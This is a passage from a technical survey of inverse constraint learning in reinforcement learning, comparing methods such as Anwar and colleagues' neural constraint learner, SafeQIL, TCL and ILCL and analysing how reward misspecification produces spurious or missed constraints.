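The printed formula also fails when rewards are negative, as they are in both reaching tasks, where the reward is minus the path length. With a δ of 0.03, a 10.3-metre path scores −10.3 × 0.97, or about −9.99, so it counts as better than a demonstrated 10-metre path, which scores −10. Unless the code handles the sign differently, the margin lets in slightly worse paths as evidence instead of excluding slightly better ones.

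Chou and colleagues avoid this by working with positive costs and keeping only trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. They warn that a large δ may leave little to learn. In the two-road example, if the driver takes 26 minutes on the ridge road, δ must be at least 0.3 to avoid a false ban on the 20-minute quarry road. But the two travel times would be the same if the quarry road really were closed, so the method would miss a real closure too.

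A percentage margin also makes some otherwise harmless errors matter. Suppose the demonstration earns 100, an alternative earns 110 and δ is 0.05. The alternative passes because 95% of 110 is 104.5, which is more than 100. If a shaping bonus adds 200 to both totals, the alternative fails because 95% of 310 is 294.5, which is less than 300. Rescaling the reward doesn't affect this test because it multiplies both sides equally. The likelihood threshold, by contrast, is affected by rescaling but not by added constants.

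### Results from reward inference

The main theory of misspecification concerns inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is unknown and the possible mistake is a wrong model of how people act on their rewards, whereas in constraint inference the constraint is unknown and the supplied reward is part of the model of behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment by Skalse and Abate (2024), explicitly excludes environments with constraints.

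Skalse and Abate's 2022 definition of robustness does carry over. Let f be the assumed rule that turns a reward into behaviour, and g the demonstrator's actual rule. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), for instance because they rank policies in the same order. The definition also requires f to give equivalent answers when the model is correct, and to be able to produce every behaviour that g can.

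For constraint inference, we can replace the rewards with constraints. Let f(C) be the behaviour that the supplied reward predicts under constraint C, and g(C) the behaviour that the demonstrator's reward produces. The method is robust to the reward error if f(C₁) = g(C₂) implies that C₁ and C₂ permit the same things. Learned penalties fail this test whenever the error is large enough to change what the penalty permits, because p* + e under the wrong reward produces the same behaviour as p* under the right one. With strict bans and noisy choices, the requirement about possible behaviours often fails instead. No set of bans can reproduce the behaviour of a driver who occasionally takes a route that the supplied reward overrates, which causes the large KL divergence described earlier.

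In their 2024 sensitivity paper, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of testing whether they are equivalent. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or environment dynamics are even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two rewards are nearly unrelated. The proof assumes the learner can infer any reward, including one with a very large shaping term that is harmless only under the assumed discount factor.

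A fixed supplied reward limits this damage. If its shaping uses a discount factor of 0.99 and the demonstrator uses 0.95, the leftover error per step is about 0.04 times the potential Φ(s), or 2 points where Φ(s) is 50. The theorems matter more when the learned penalty can take any value, because it is then as flexible as an inferred reward.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a worst-case result and a reassuring one. The worst-case result proves that for any dataset in a task with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator almost identical to the assumed model for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest possible value. The construction is adversarial, and in the paper's example it multiplies the demonstrator's preference for a tiny range around the one observed action by a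 billion, but only for certain rewards.

Their positive result assumes that one reward fits the data best and that the policies are strongly log-concave, meaning that the fit worsens at a guaranteed rate, set by a constant c, as the parameters move away from the best ones. Then

average squared parameter error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the divergence is between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one, both under the true reward. The bound is linear in the squared error, so reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the guaranteed distance only tenfold. In their experiments with grids and a simulated moon lander, including one based on 10 human players, the reward error shrank as the human model improved. Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely single out one reward, and that two rewards with nearly equal parameters can rank policies in opposite orders.

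The linear bound can carry over to smooth penalties. With plentiful data, the best-fitting parameters can fit better than the true ones by at most the KL divergence, because no model fits better than the demonstrator's own policy. When this difference in fit is small, log-concavity implies that the two sets of parameters are close. The same argument holds when the parameters describe a penalty and the divergence comes from a wrong reward. But the constant factor in the bound may be large. For a penalty on route D, which the driver takes on 3.4% of trips, c is at most 0.034 × 0.966, or about 0.033. The bound therefore multiplies the divergence by about 60 or more.

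The bound does not cover strict bans, because adding a ban cuts a route's probability to zero in one step. If a route is close to the threshold, an arbitrarily small reward error can decide whether the method bans it, just as a tiny slope error created a false limit under the exact KKT test. Hong and colleagues needed a contrived demonstrator to produce this kind of instability in reward inference, but it can arise in constraint inference with an ordinary demonstrator.

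## Constraints used to repair a faulty reward

A designer who knows that a reward is incomplete may want the inferred constraints to make up for what is missing. Anwar and colleagues give this as a reason to use constraint inference. They argue that designers prefer simple rewards, and that a reward such as "minimise travel time" suits a human driver only because the driver also follows many unspoken rules, which a program lacks.

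In the lion cartoon described earlier, the simulator has both bridges but no lion, so an agent trained only to reach the goal quickly takes the lower bridge, where a lion would eat it in the real world. The expert's longer route looks like a mistake under the stated reward, but the learner treats that route as correct and avoids the lower bridge "for some unknown reason".

The repair works whatever the expert's reason for avoiding the lower bridge. Suppose the bridge has a toll instead of a lion, and the designer left the toll out of the reward. The learner infers the same ban, and on this journey the ban produces the right route. As with learned penalties, the inferred constraint compensates for the reward error, so the agent can copy the expert despite the faulty reward. The reason matters when the agent carries cargo worth far more than the toll. The agent should still refuse the lower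 bridge if there is a lion, but it should pay and cross if there is only a toll.

### Learning bans with a neural network

Scobee and Sastry's loop tests candidate bans one at a time, which is impractical for a robot with a continuous range of positions and speeds. Anwar and colleagues train a neural network instead. It gives each state-action pair a score ζ(s, a) between 0 and 1, close to 1 if the pair is allowed and close to 0 if it is forbidden. A trajectory's score, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step is enough to rule it out. Many scores slightly below 1 also lower the product. If each of 200 steps scores 0.99, the trajectory scores only 0.13.

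The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy in the simulator to earn as much supplied reward as it can while keeping its expected cost, the average of 1 − ζ(τ), below a very small cap α.
2. Record trajectories from this policy.
3. Adjust the network to raise the scores of the demonstrations relative to those of the simulated trajectories.

The first step looks for the policy that maximises

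J(π) + H(π)/β − λ( E[1 − ζ(τ)] − α )

where H(π) measures how random the policy is and β describes how reliably the demonstrator picks the best option. The weight λ rises while the cost exceeds the cap. In the published settings, the weight on randomness is zero, so the policy simply pursues the highest score. This brings the method close to the strict rule of the two-road example.

The third step follows the gradient of the likelihood from maximum likelihood inference, with ζ in place of a list of bans:

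∇L = [average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations] − [average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the simulated trajectories].

The supplied reward does not appear in this formula and affects the network only by determining which states and actions the simulated policy visits. The network therefore gets many examples to forbid when the reward overrates an action, and few when it underrates one.

Training a new policy after every adjustment to the network would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues adjust the network several times per policy. They reweight the old trajectories by the ratio of new scores to old ones, and stop when the policy is too far out of date. Both the reweighting and the early stopping were important on a simulated running robot.

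A regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, favours a small number of constraints by subtracting δ|1 − ζ(τ)| for each trajectory, with δ below 1. It gives little protection against a reward error. If the simulated policy takes a step that the expert never takes, the gradient lowers that step's score with a strength of 1/ζ, which is at least 1. The regulariser raises the score with a strength of at most δ (if the program averages both terms over trajectories), so the step is still banned. The regulariser can change the outcome mainly for steps that both the expert and the policy take.

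### Stopping an agent from cheating

Anwar and colleagues tested the repair on reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing the intended task. Their environment, LapGridWorld, is a rectangular track on an 11-by-11 grid. The agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise and earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar.

The designer wants clockwise laps, but the reward doesn't depend on them. An agent can therefore repeatedly step off a dollar tile and back on until the episode ends. Ignoring discounting, this earns 3 points every two moves, or 300 points in 200 moves. Clockwise laps earn less whenever fewer than half of the tiles have a dollar.

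The method received one 200-step recording of an expert driving round as intended. Anwar and colleagues compared the method with two baselines. One used an ordinary classifier trained to tell the expert's trajectories from the agent's. The other, GAIL-Constraint, adapted a well-known imitation method by adding log ζ to the supplied reward, so a ζ score of 0.05 deducts about 3 points, the value of one dollar tile.

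The paper's method and GAIL-Constraint both reached the expert's level over five random seeds, while the ordinary classifier did much worse. The paper reports these results as training curves, without a table of final scores. On this task, a learned penalty subtracted from the reward worked as well as a learned constraint.

In the recording, the expert drives clockwise all the way round, so the network can stop the cheating only by rejecting anticlockwise moves. Driving anticlockwise isn't dangerous in itself, so the network has learned a spurious constraint, though it does exactly what the designer wants. The ban becomes a nuisance if the agent later has to fetch something from the tile just behind it. On a 40-tile track, the agent would have to drive 39 tiles clockwise instead of backing up by one.

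### Could the transfer tests tell a rule from a correction?

Anwar and colleagues ran their transfer tests with a constraint learned from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, rather than with the LapGridWorld ban. Ant's usual reward is for moving forward. They instead rewarded distance in any direction and put everything behind x = −3 off limits, because walking backwards is easier for the robot. The method learned this constraint from 45 demonstrations of 500 steps each.

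They then applied the constraint to two other agents. Ant-Broken is the same robot with two legs disabled. Point is a simpler robot that earns reward by circling the origin at a distance of 10 units, and about 40% of its circle lies in the forbidden area. Both agents reached expert-level performance with the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method. With constraints from either baseline, the agents broke no rules but earned less than an agent trained without constraints, even though that agent's episodes ended at its first violation.

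The Ant-Broken test can't separate a safety rule from a reward correction, because the reward stays the same. Any errors in the reward for Ant remain in Ant-Broken, so a correction learned on Ant would still apply.

Because Point has a new reward, a real rule and a correction to Ant's reward could lead it to behave differently. For example, a second Ant expert might have no forbidden area behind it but walk forward because its owner prefers that. Its recordings could look much like the first expert's, and the method would then infer much the same boundary. Point should be free to complete its circle in this case, but the inferred boundary would block 40% of it. Anwar and colleagues tested only the case in which the boundary was real and the reward needed no correction, and showed that the network could locate that boundary well enough to guide a different body with a different goal. For Point,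 they retrained the network on Ant's x and y coordinates alone, so it could learn only a rule about position.

The Point test could still have exposed some spurious constraints, because an unnecessary ban that blocked Point's path would have lowered its reward. The test revealed the baselines' excessive caution in this way. But the original task contained no reward error that could have produced such a ban.

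A better test would use two experts who behave identically for different reasons. On the lap track, one could be obeying a one-way rule while the other wants clockwise laps. The new task could reward a delivery to the tile behind the agent. The first expert would have to travel almost a full lap to get there, but the second could take a single step back. The method would receive the same recordings and supplied reward in both cases, so it would be wrong about one of the experts, as with the two roads. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as demonstrations on other tasks or a person who knows the expert's reasons.

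Later transfer experiments leave the same question open. Yue and colleagues found that learned corrections became unsafe when the rewards grew, but the forbidden squares in their experiments were true constraints. They warn against judging a constraint by safety alone, since a method could pass by blocking everything the expert never did. They also prove a bound on how much performance a transferred cost can lose, assuming that the learned cost already works nearly as well as the true cost with the new reward and the old dynamics. A correction made for the old reward can violate this assumption even if the dynamics stay the same.

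Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint for each of several robot bodies and keeping only what all the constraints forbid, so that the result depends less on any one body. This would not remove a correction for a faulty reward if the demonstrators shared the preference that the reward left out, because every constraint would include the same correction.

### Treating the constraint as a correction

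As described earlier, Hugessen and colleagues dropped the separate λ, which also removed the constrained problem that Anwar and colleagues solve in every round. They compared their method with the version of Anwar and colleagues' method in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, on five simulated robots with five seeds each. Their basic variant broke the rules in a smaller share of episodes than Anwar and colleagues' method, and their full variant also earned more reward before the first violation. Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that their method is always better, partly because the two programs trained their policies with different algorithms. All of these tests used the original environments, where a rule and a correction to the reward serve the same purpose.

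*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post on the same method, calls the learned constraint a reward "correction". It also describes a rare test in which the demonstrator was clearly not pursuing the supplied reward. The task is to drive a small simulated car in the right-hand lane, and the supplied reward is speed. The expert is a controller that steers towards a point ahead on the lane's centre line, so it does not maximise speed.

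A car trained on speed alone drove well but strayed from its lane. With the learned correction, the car still covered a long distance and, on the larger of two loops, spent nearly twice as much time in its lane. A hand-designed reward and a reward learned from scratch mostly produced cars that kept to the lane but hardly moved. These results support repairing a faulty reward, because the correction made a crude reward useful where a more careful one failed. But the measures were distance, heading and time in lane, and they can't show whether the correction contains a lane rule or copies the controller's habit of following the centre line, since either could improve heading and time in lane.

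Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, present their correction as a repair to the reward, not as a constraint. Their method uses people's preferences between pairs of trajectories to learn a term that is added to the designer's faulty reward. They note that correcting a few transitions may be enough to restore the best behaviour. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer preferences than methods that learn a reward from scratch.

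The LapGridWorld ban also seems better labeled a "repair", since a later designer would then know to discard it along with the reward it was made for. Reusing a penalty can fail even when no reward is faulty. Lindner and colleagues prove that two tasks can have the same constraints and known rewards, yet no single penalty will work for both.

### SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros raise a different objection to Anwar and colleagues' method. Because a trajectory's score is a product of its steps' scores, a single unfamiliar step can rule out the whole trajectory and make the agent too cautious. A high reward can also lead the agent into danger where the network gives uncertain scores, near 0.5. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, changes how much value the agent assigns to each step instead of inferring a constraint.

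SafeQIL trains a network to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The agent then learns from a blended reward:

R = φ(s) · r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) · ln φ(s)

In a familiar state, φ is close to 1 and the supplied reward counts almost in full. In an unfamiliar state, a penalty largely replaces it. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than the closest demonstrated one. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so this is presumably a slip.)

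SafeQIL still assumes that the agent observes the task reward, but the blend reduces the effect of some reward errors. Suppose the supplied reward overrates a step by 3 points. If φ is 0.9, the blended reward rises by 2.7. If φ is 0.1, it rises by only 0.3, and the penalty deducts about 2.1. Because φ is low for behaviour that nobody demonstrated, reward errors there, which do the most harm in constraint inference, have little effect. Correct rewards for such behaviour also have little effect, so the agent will tend to avoid a permitted shortcut that nobody demonstrated. SafeQIL learns a policy without a separate constraint, so it has no prohibition, real or spurious, to apply to another task.

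Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four simulated tasks, using 40 keyboard-controlled human demonstrations for each. The table gives average reward and safety cost per episode over three seeds. They ran Anwar and colleagues' method with two groups of settings.

| Task | Human demonstrator, reward / cost | Unconstrained agent | Anwar and colleagues' method | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 23.2 / 63 and −0.5 / 43 | 5.3 / 34 |
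| Drive in a circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 28.4 / 178 and 8.2 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | 0.3 / 222 and −15.8 / 146 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | 0.0 / 203 and 1.2 / 179 | −0.6 / 57 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than Anwar and colleagues' method on every task, but its rewards were negative on the last two. Papadopoulos and Vouros's figures don't fully support their claim that SafeQIL consistently reduces violations compared with explicit constraint inference. A variant from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, which estimates a probability distribution over constraints, had lower average costs than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although its reward collapsed on two of them.

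This test is more realistic than most because its demonstrators are people steering with a keyboard, who are unlikely to maximise the supplied reward exactly. On the first task, they earned less than half the unconstrained agent's reward. Some of that gap comes from acting safely, and some may come from clumsiness or from preferences that the reward omits, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

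Papadopoulos and Vouros tried two, four and eight times as many demonstrations on two tasks, and most of the methods generally got worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so similar situations led to different actions. They expect this drift to hurt constraint inference most, because a single boundary then has to fit conflicting recordings. They did not test this explanation. A demonstrator whose priorities change while the supplied reward stays fixed would produce the same kind of conflict.

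## Treating the reward as uncertain or learning it jointly

A designer can give the method a range of rewards that the demonstrator might have had, rather than a single one, or have it learn the reward and the constraint from the same demonstrations. Either way, the designer no longer has to get the reward exactly right. But the method must then assume something else, either which rewards are possible or what separates a preference from a rule, and that assumption can be wrong too.

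### Solving for the cost and the constraint together

The 2020 method of Chou and colleagues, described earlier with a fixed cost, also works when the cost has unknown parameters. For example, if a robot's cost is a weighted sum of its horizontal and vertical movement and the designer doesn't know the weights, the method solves for the weights and the constraint together, using the same KKT conditions.

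Write γ for the unknown parameters of the cost and θ for those of the constraint. The function g(p, θ) is positive where the constraint forbids state p. A pair (θ, γ) is consistent if every demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions under it, and F is the set of all θ that belong to at least one consistent pair. The method then defines two sets:

guaranteed safe = { p : g(p, θ) ≤ 0 for every θ in F }

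guaranteed unsafe = { p : g(p, θ) > 0 for every θ in F }

To classify a state, the program adds the requirement that the state is forbidden and searches for a consistent pair. If none exists, the state is guaranteed safe. The program then requires the state to be permitted and searches again. If no consistent pair exists this time, the state is guaranteed unsafe. If both searches succeed, the state stays unclassified. The searches are mixed-integer linear programs, and solvers can establish when these have no solution. This works if the cost depends linearly on γ, even if it depends on the path in a complicated way. A related program finds the largest safe box around a given state, which a planner can use as certified free space.

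Chou and colleagues prove that, for a known cost, the guaranteed safe set lies inside the true safe set and the guaranteed unsafe set lies inside the true unsafe set, if the learner knows the form of the constraint exactly and the demonstrations are locally optimal. The same proof covers an uncertain cost if the designer's range for γ includes the true value, because the true θ then belongs to F.

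Allowing more costs can only add members to F, and the members of a larger F agree on fewer states. Uncertainty about the cost can therefore only reduce what the method learns, as Chou and colleagues note.

### Two parameters against twenty

The size of the reduction depends on which costs the designer adds. Chou and colleagues compare two choices on the same pair of demonstrations, in which a point moves around a rectangular obstacle.

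- Set A has two unknown weights, one on squared horizontal steps and one on squared vertical steps. Each can lie anywhere between −5 and 5.
- Set B has 20 unknown weights, on the 2nd, 4th, 6th and so on up to the 20th powers of the horizontal and vertical steps. Each lies between 0.001 and 5.

With Set A, both guaranteed sets are empty. With Set B, the method recovers the obstacle and the free space completely.

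Set A fails because its weights can be negative. If both weights are −1, the demonstrator prefers long paths, and the recorded detours are locally optimal even without an obstacle. Every weight in Set B penalises movement, so a demonstrator would take a detour only to avoid something.

The path through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) from the earlier section is an example. With a weight of γ on squared vertical steps, moving the middle point down lowers the cost at a rate of 4γ. A positive rate implies an obstacle below the point, a rate of zero implies no obstacle, and a negative rate implies one above it. Under Set A, the rate can be anything from −20 to 20, so all three are possible. Under Set B, it can be anything from 0.22 to 1,100. Its size is extremely uncertain, but it is always positive, so the obstacle is always below. The multiplier in the KKT equations absorbs the uncertainty about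 size.

The number of unknown parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much the method can learn. A better guide is whether the set includes a cost that would leave the demonstrator indifferent between the demonstrated behaviour and the alternatives. In this example, even restricting Set A to weights between 0 and 5 would not help, because it would still include a demonstrator with two zero weights, who is indifferent between all paths. Set B's lower limit of 0.001, though small, excludes that demonstrator.

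### When the true cost lies outside the set

A designer might respond by keeping the set narrow, but if the true cost then falls outside it, the true constraint may be missing from F and the theorem no longer applies. This can happen in the earlier one-dimensional example, where the demonstrator wants to be at 2 and stops there, and the real upper limit is 5. The learner is given that the reward is −(x − target)² and that there is an upper limit, but it has only a range for the target.

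| Targets the learner allows | Upper limits consistent with stopping at 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 2 | Certifies everything above 2 as unsafe, wrongly up to 5 |
| 2.5 to 4 | 2 | The same wrong certificate |
| 1 to 4 | Any limit of 2 or more | Leaves everything above 2 unclassified |
| 0 to 1.5 | None | No solution |

Widening the range from a single value to 2.5–4 makes the learner look more cautious but doesn't change the result, because every target in that range still requires a limit at 2. The error disappears only when the range includes a target of 2. In the last row, the range is wrong, but the designer can detect this from the equations.

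The approach in the third row can also miss real limits. If the demonstrator had wanted 3 and a real limit had stopped them at 2, the learner would still have left everything above 2 unclassified. A designer who allows that the demonstrator may have stopped by choice loses the evidence for a limit in both cases. This is still better than a false certificate, because a planner can treat unclassified states with caution and ask for more information about them.

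Realistic tasks make it hard to list all the plausible costs. In one experiment, Chou and colleagues used virtual reality to record five human demonstrations for a seven-jointed robot bartender. The cost was total joint movement, and the 15 unknown constraint parameters included those for a box around the customer, who might find sweeping motions aggressive. Some people might keep the arm further away than politeness requires. A cost family that measures only joint movement can't represent that habit, however many weights it has, so the method would have to infer a larger box.

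### The ambiguity in learning both

Some methods go further and learn the reward from the demonstrations, with no list of candidate values. If a constraint acts like a penalty p, the demonstrations reveal at most the difference r − p. Any function f can move from one part to the other without changing that difference:

(r + f) − (p + f) = r − p.

A driver's avoidance of a road could reflect a dislike, a rule or any mixture of the two. Gaurav and colleagues cite this ambiguity as their reason for assuming a known reward. It also affects strict bans, since a strong enough dislike makes a demonstrator avoid something just as reliably. Anyone learning both the reward and the constraints must therefore decide in advance which kinds of behaviour count as preferences and which as constraints.

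### Goals are places and constraints are steady measurements

Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) make this decision in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by severely restricting the reward. Their method cuts a single demonstration into segments. Each segment has a subgoal, which must be a state the demonstrator visited, and the reward is 1 at the subgoal and 0 elsewhere. The number of segments is not fixed in advance, because the prior allows more for more complicated demonstrations.

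Everything about how the demonstrator reached the subgoal is a candidate for a constraint. The method looks for features, such as the distance from a wall or the angle of a tool, that stay roughly constant during a segment. For each of them it requires

| f − f̂ | ≤ ζ,

where f is the current value of the feature, f̂ is its average over the segment and ζ is a tolerance that the researchers tune. A segment either has all of these constraints or none of them. The method repeatedly samples divisions of the demonstration, subgoals and constraints, favouring combinations under which the recorded actions would have been a good way to reach the subgoals.

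The method separates preferences from constraints by assuming that people have preferences about where to go, while rules govern how they get there. This works well for some preferences. If a driver makes a detour for coffee, the method can treat the café as a subgoal, so it doesn't have to infer a constraint against the direct road to explain the detour.

The method can mistake a preference about manner for a safety constraint. Suppose a driver holds a steady 70 km/h because the car is quiet at that speed. With a tolerance of 5 km/h, the method can infer a rule that forbids driving below 65 or above 75 km/h. It can also miss real limits. If a driver's speed varies between 60 and 100 km/h under a limit of 100, the method excludes speed as a feature because it isn't steady.

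The approach did very well where rules actually governed how a task was done. Park and colleagues gave one demonstration of passing a clamp along a straight pipe, which requires keeping the clamp aligned with the pipe. They then tested the approach from 100 starting positions on each of four simulated pipes. The table shows successes out of 100, with results for two settings where they varied the number of subgoals.

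| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Learned reward without constraints | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals without constraints | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Subgoals with constraints | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 97 and 98 | 95 and 98 |

Every pipe physically required alignment, so treating consistent behaviour as a constraint helped the method on this test. If a demonstrator had a consistent but unnecessary habit, the method would have inferred the same kind of constraint from it, which might have made a new pipe harder to pass.

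### Nested maximum likelihood

In *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (2022), Liu and Zhu learn the rewards together with the constraints. They study several interacting experts whose demonstrations are spread across a group of learners. The learners estimate the constraints in an outer loop, and for each estimate, an inner loop finds the corresponding rewards and policies. The survey by Liu and colleagues classifies this as a maximum likelihood method because it looks for the combination that makes the demonstrations most probable.

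*Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) reverses the order for demonstrations that arrive over time. The outer problem estimates the rewards, and the inner one learns the constraints and policies. Neither order can resolve the ambiguity by itself, because two combinations of reward and constraint that predict the same behaviour give the demonstrations the same probability, regardless of which loop learns the reward and which learns the constraint.

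The survey describes a version in which rewards and constraints are linear in their parameters, so each is a weighted sum of chosen features. In penalty form, the reward and constraint can be separated only if no combination of the reward's features equals a combination of the constraint's features. The split then depends on which features the designer chooses for each. If exposure to lorries is only a constraint feature, the method will treat every driver's dislike of lorries as a constraint. If it is only a reward feature, the method will treat a real ban on sharing a road with lorries as a dislike. If it is both, the data can't determine the split.

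Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, get the missing information from related tasks. They use these tasks to learn one prior for rewards and another for constraints, then adapt both to a new task using only a few demonstrations. A prior can favour one of several explanations that fit the demonstrations equally well. But if the learner represented a common dislike as a constraint in the earlier tasks, the prior will favour the same mistake on the new task, and a few demonstrations may not be enough to correct it.

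### A task reward and a remainder

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, ask the designer for a space of possible task rewards instead of one reward. Their method, transferable constraint learning (TCL), works as follows:

1. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find an overall reward r that explains the demonstrations, including whatever the demonstrator avoided because of constraints.
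2. Within the designer's space, find the task reward whose policy is closest to the policy for r, as measured by the KL divergence.
3. Subtract this task reward from r. The remainder, with its sign reversed, is the constraint cost.
4. On a new task, combine the remainder with a new task reward, and require the cost at every step to stay below the highest cost found anywhere in the demonstrations.

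The method assumes that the designer's space contains everything that belongs to the task and nothing that belongs to the constraint. The four-route example shows what happens when this assumption fails. As in the section on penalties, the driver's overall values for A, B, C and D are −1, 2, 1 and −1. The value for A includes a real penalty of 4, and the value for D includes a deduction of 4 for the driver's dislike of lorries. Suppose for now that the method gives every feature in the space its correct weight.

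| Features in the task-reward space | Remaining penalty on A, B, C, D | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 4, 0, 0, 4 | Spurious constraint on D |
| Travel time, lorries | 4, 0, 0, 0 | Correct |
| Travel time, lorries, a separate value for each road | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Missed constraint on A |

The first row reproduces the error of a supplied reward that omits lorries. In the last row, the space can express any reward, so the closest task reward is the overall reward and nothing is left to infer as a constraint. Enlarging the space to avoid spurious constraints therefore risks missing real ones.

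Even a well-chosen space may not lead to the correct weights. Suppose the space contains the correct task values of 3, 2, 1 and −1, and only their overall scale is unknown. The correct scale is 1, but at that scale the task reward predicts that the driver will usually take A, which the driver rarely does. For a single choice between the four routes, the KL divergence is 1.59 at the correct scale and reaches its minimum of 0.73 at a scale of about 0.1. The remainder then puts penalties of 3.1 on A, 0.9 on C and 2.7 on D, relative to B, so most of the driver's ordinary preferences are counted as part of the constraint. On trips where A isn't available, the same calculation gives a scale of exactly 1. Separating the task reward from the constraint should therefore work better when the demonstrator spends much of the time in places where the constraint makes no difference.

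The cost limit in the fourth step equals the highest cost of any demonstrated step, so one careless step in the recordings can loosen the constraint everywhere.

Jang and colleagues tested TCL on three simulated tasks, with 32 demonstrations of each. In the main task, a robot carries an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The task-reward space used only the positions of the tray and the goal, so tilt could appear only in the remainder. They then tested the learned constraint in 6,000 new situations, some with differently shaped objects. TCL succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases. With new objects, its success rate was as much as 72% higher than the next best method's, which was Anwar and colleagues' known-reward method. That method, Gaurav and colleagues' method and a rule based on Park and colleagues' feature ranges performed similarly to one another with familiar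 start and goal positions, but all three succeeded much less often with new objects.

Jang and colleagues attribute the drop to parts of the task that remained in the other methods' constraints. To check this on a simpler reaching task, they measured the correlation between each method's inferred constraint and the true task reward. It was close to zero for TCL and high for the others. TCL's constraint also had the highest correlation with the true constraint.

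These results support the split when the designer knows which features belong to the task. They provide less evidence about reward errors, because Jang and colleagues did not vary the predefined reward given to the known-reward methods. A constraint can also be spurious even if its correlation with the task reward is low. For example, a dislike of lorries may be unrelated to travel time, so a constraint that included it could still pass the test.

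### A test where both approaches failed

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) compared TCL with known-reward methods again, this time on rules about the order of events. In one navigation task, the agent must always avoid red regions and must avoid blue regions until it has reached a green one. In another, it must visit red, green and blue in that order. A penalty on individual states and actions can't express these rules, because whether the agent may enter a blue region depends on where it has already been.

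When Cho and colleagues transferred the learned constraints to new environments, the known-reward methods of Anwar and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs on every task, as did TCL, the other existing constraint-learning method in the comparison. The two known-reward methods earned high rewards on the last two training tasks, but only because they ignored the rules. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer either a known reward or a learned one.

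The method that did best, ILCL, takes the task reward as known. It searches for a logical formula that is satisfied by every demonstration and broken by as many of the learner's trajectories as possible. It then trains a new policy to maximise the reward under that formula, and repeats. For the first navigation task, one learned formula kept the agent at least 0.205 units from red regions and 0.267 from blue ones, compared with true distances of 0.2 and 0.25. On the hardest transfer task, inserting a peg into a tilted hole, ILCL's policy still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs, although the violations were small.

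In these tests, having the right form of constraint mattered more than how a method treated the reward. But ILCL would still be vulnerable to a reward error. If the supplied reward overrated blue regions that the demonstrator merely disliked, the learner's trajectories would enter them, and ILCL would search for a formula to exclude them. Its preference for short formulas would not help, because the very short formula "always avoid blue" would exclude them.

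### Several kinds of demonstrator

The 2026 algorithm of Shah and colleagues, multi-objective constraint inference (MOCI), learns from demonstrators who want different things. It makes several assumptions about them:

- Each demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of the same known features, such as types of terrain.
- The demonstrators fall into a number of types that the user fixes in advance, and everyone of one type has the same weights.
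- All types obey the same strict bans.
- Each demonstrator chooses trajectories with the exponential probabilities of maximum likelihood inference.

Nobody has to label the demonstrations by type. In each round, the algorithm estimates the probability that each demonstration belongs to each type and adjusts each type's weights to fit its demonstrations. It then uses the loop described earlier to add bans on unvisited states.

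Differences between demonstrators provide some protection against spurious constraints. If a person who likes rocks crosses a rocky tile, the algorithm can't ban that tile, even if everyone else avoids it. But if all the demonstrators dislike rocks, none of them crosses the tile, and the algorithm may ban it.

The weights and the bans also overlap, because either can explain why demonstrators avoid something. The algorithm adjusts each weight in proportion to how often the feature appears in the demonstrations minus how often the model predicts it will appear. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, water was forbidden and nobody entered it, so the weight on water keeps falling as long as the model predicts some trips through water. If the weight fell far enough before the search for bans, the model would predict almost no such trips, and a ban would improve the fit too little to pass the threshold.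 At the threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used in one test, this happens once the predicted share of trips through a tile falls below 4.9%. Once the algorithm has banned every water tile, the model predicts no trips through water and the weight stops falling. Whether the algorithm infers a preference or a ban can therefore depend on how long it trains the weights before it searches for bans.

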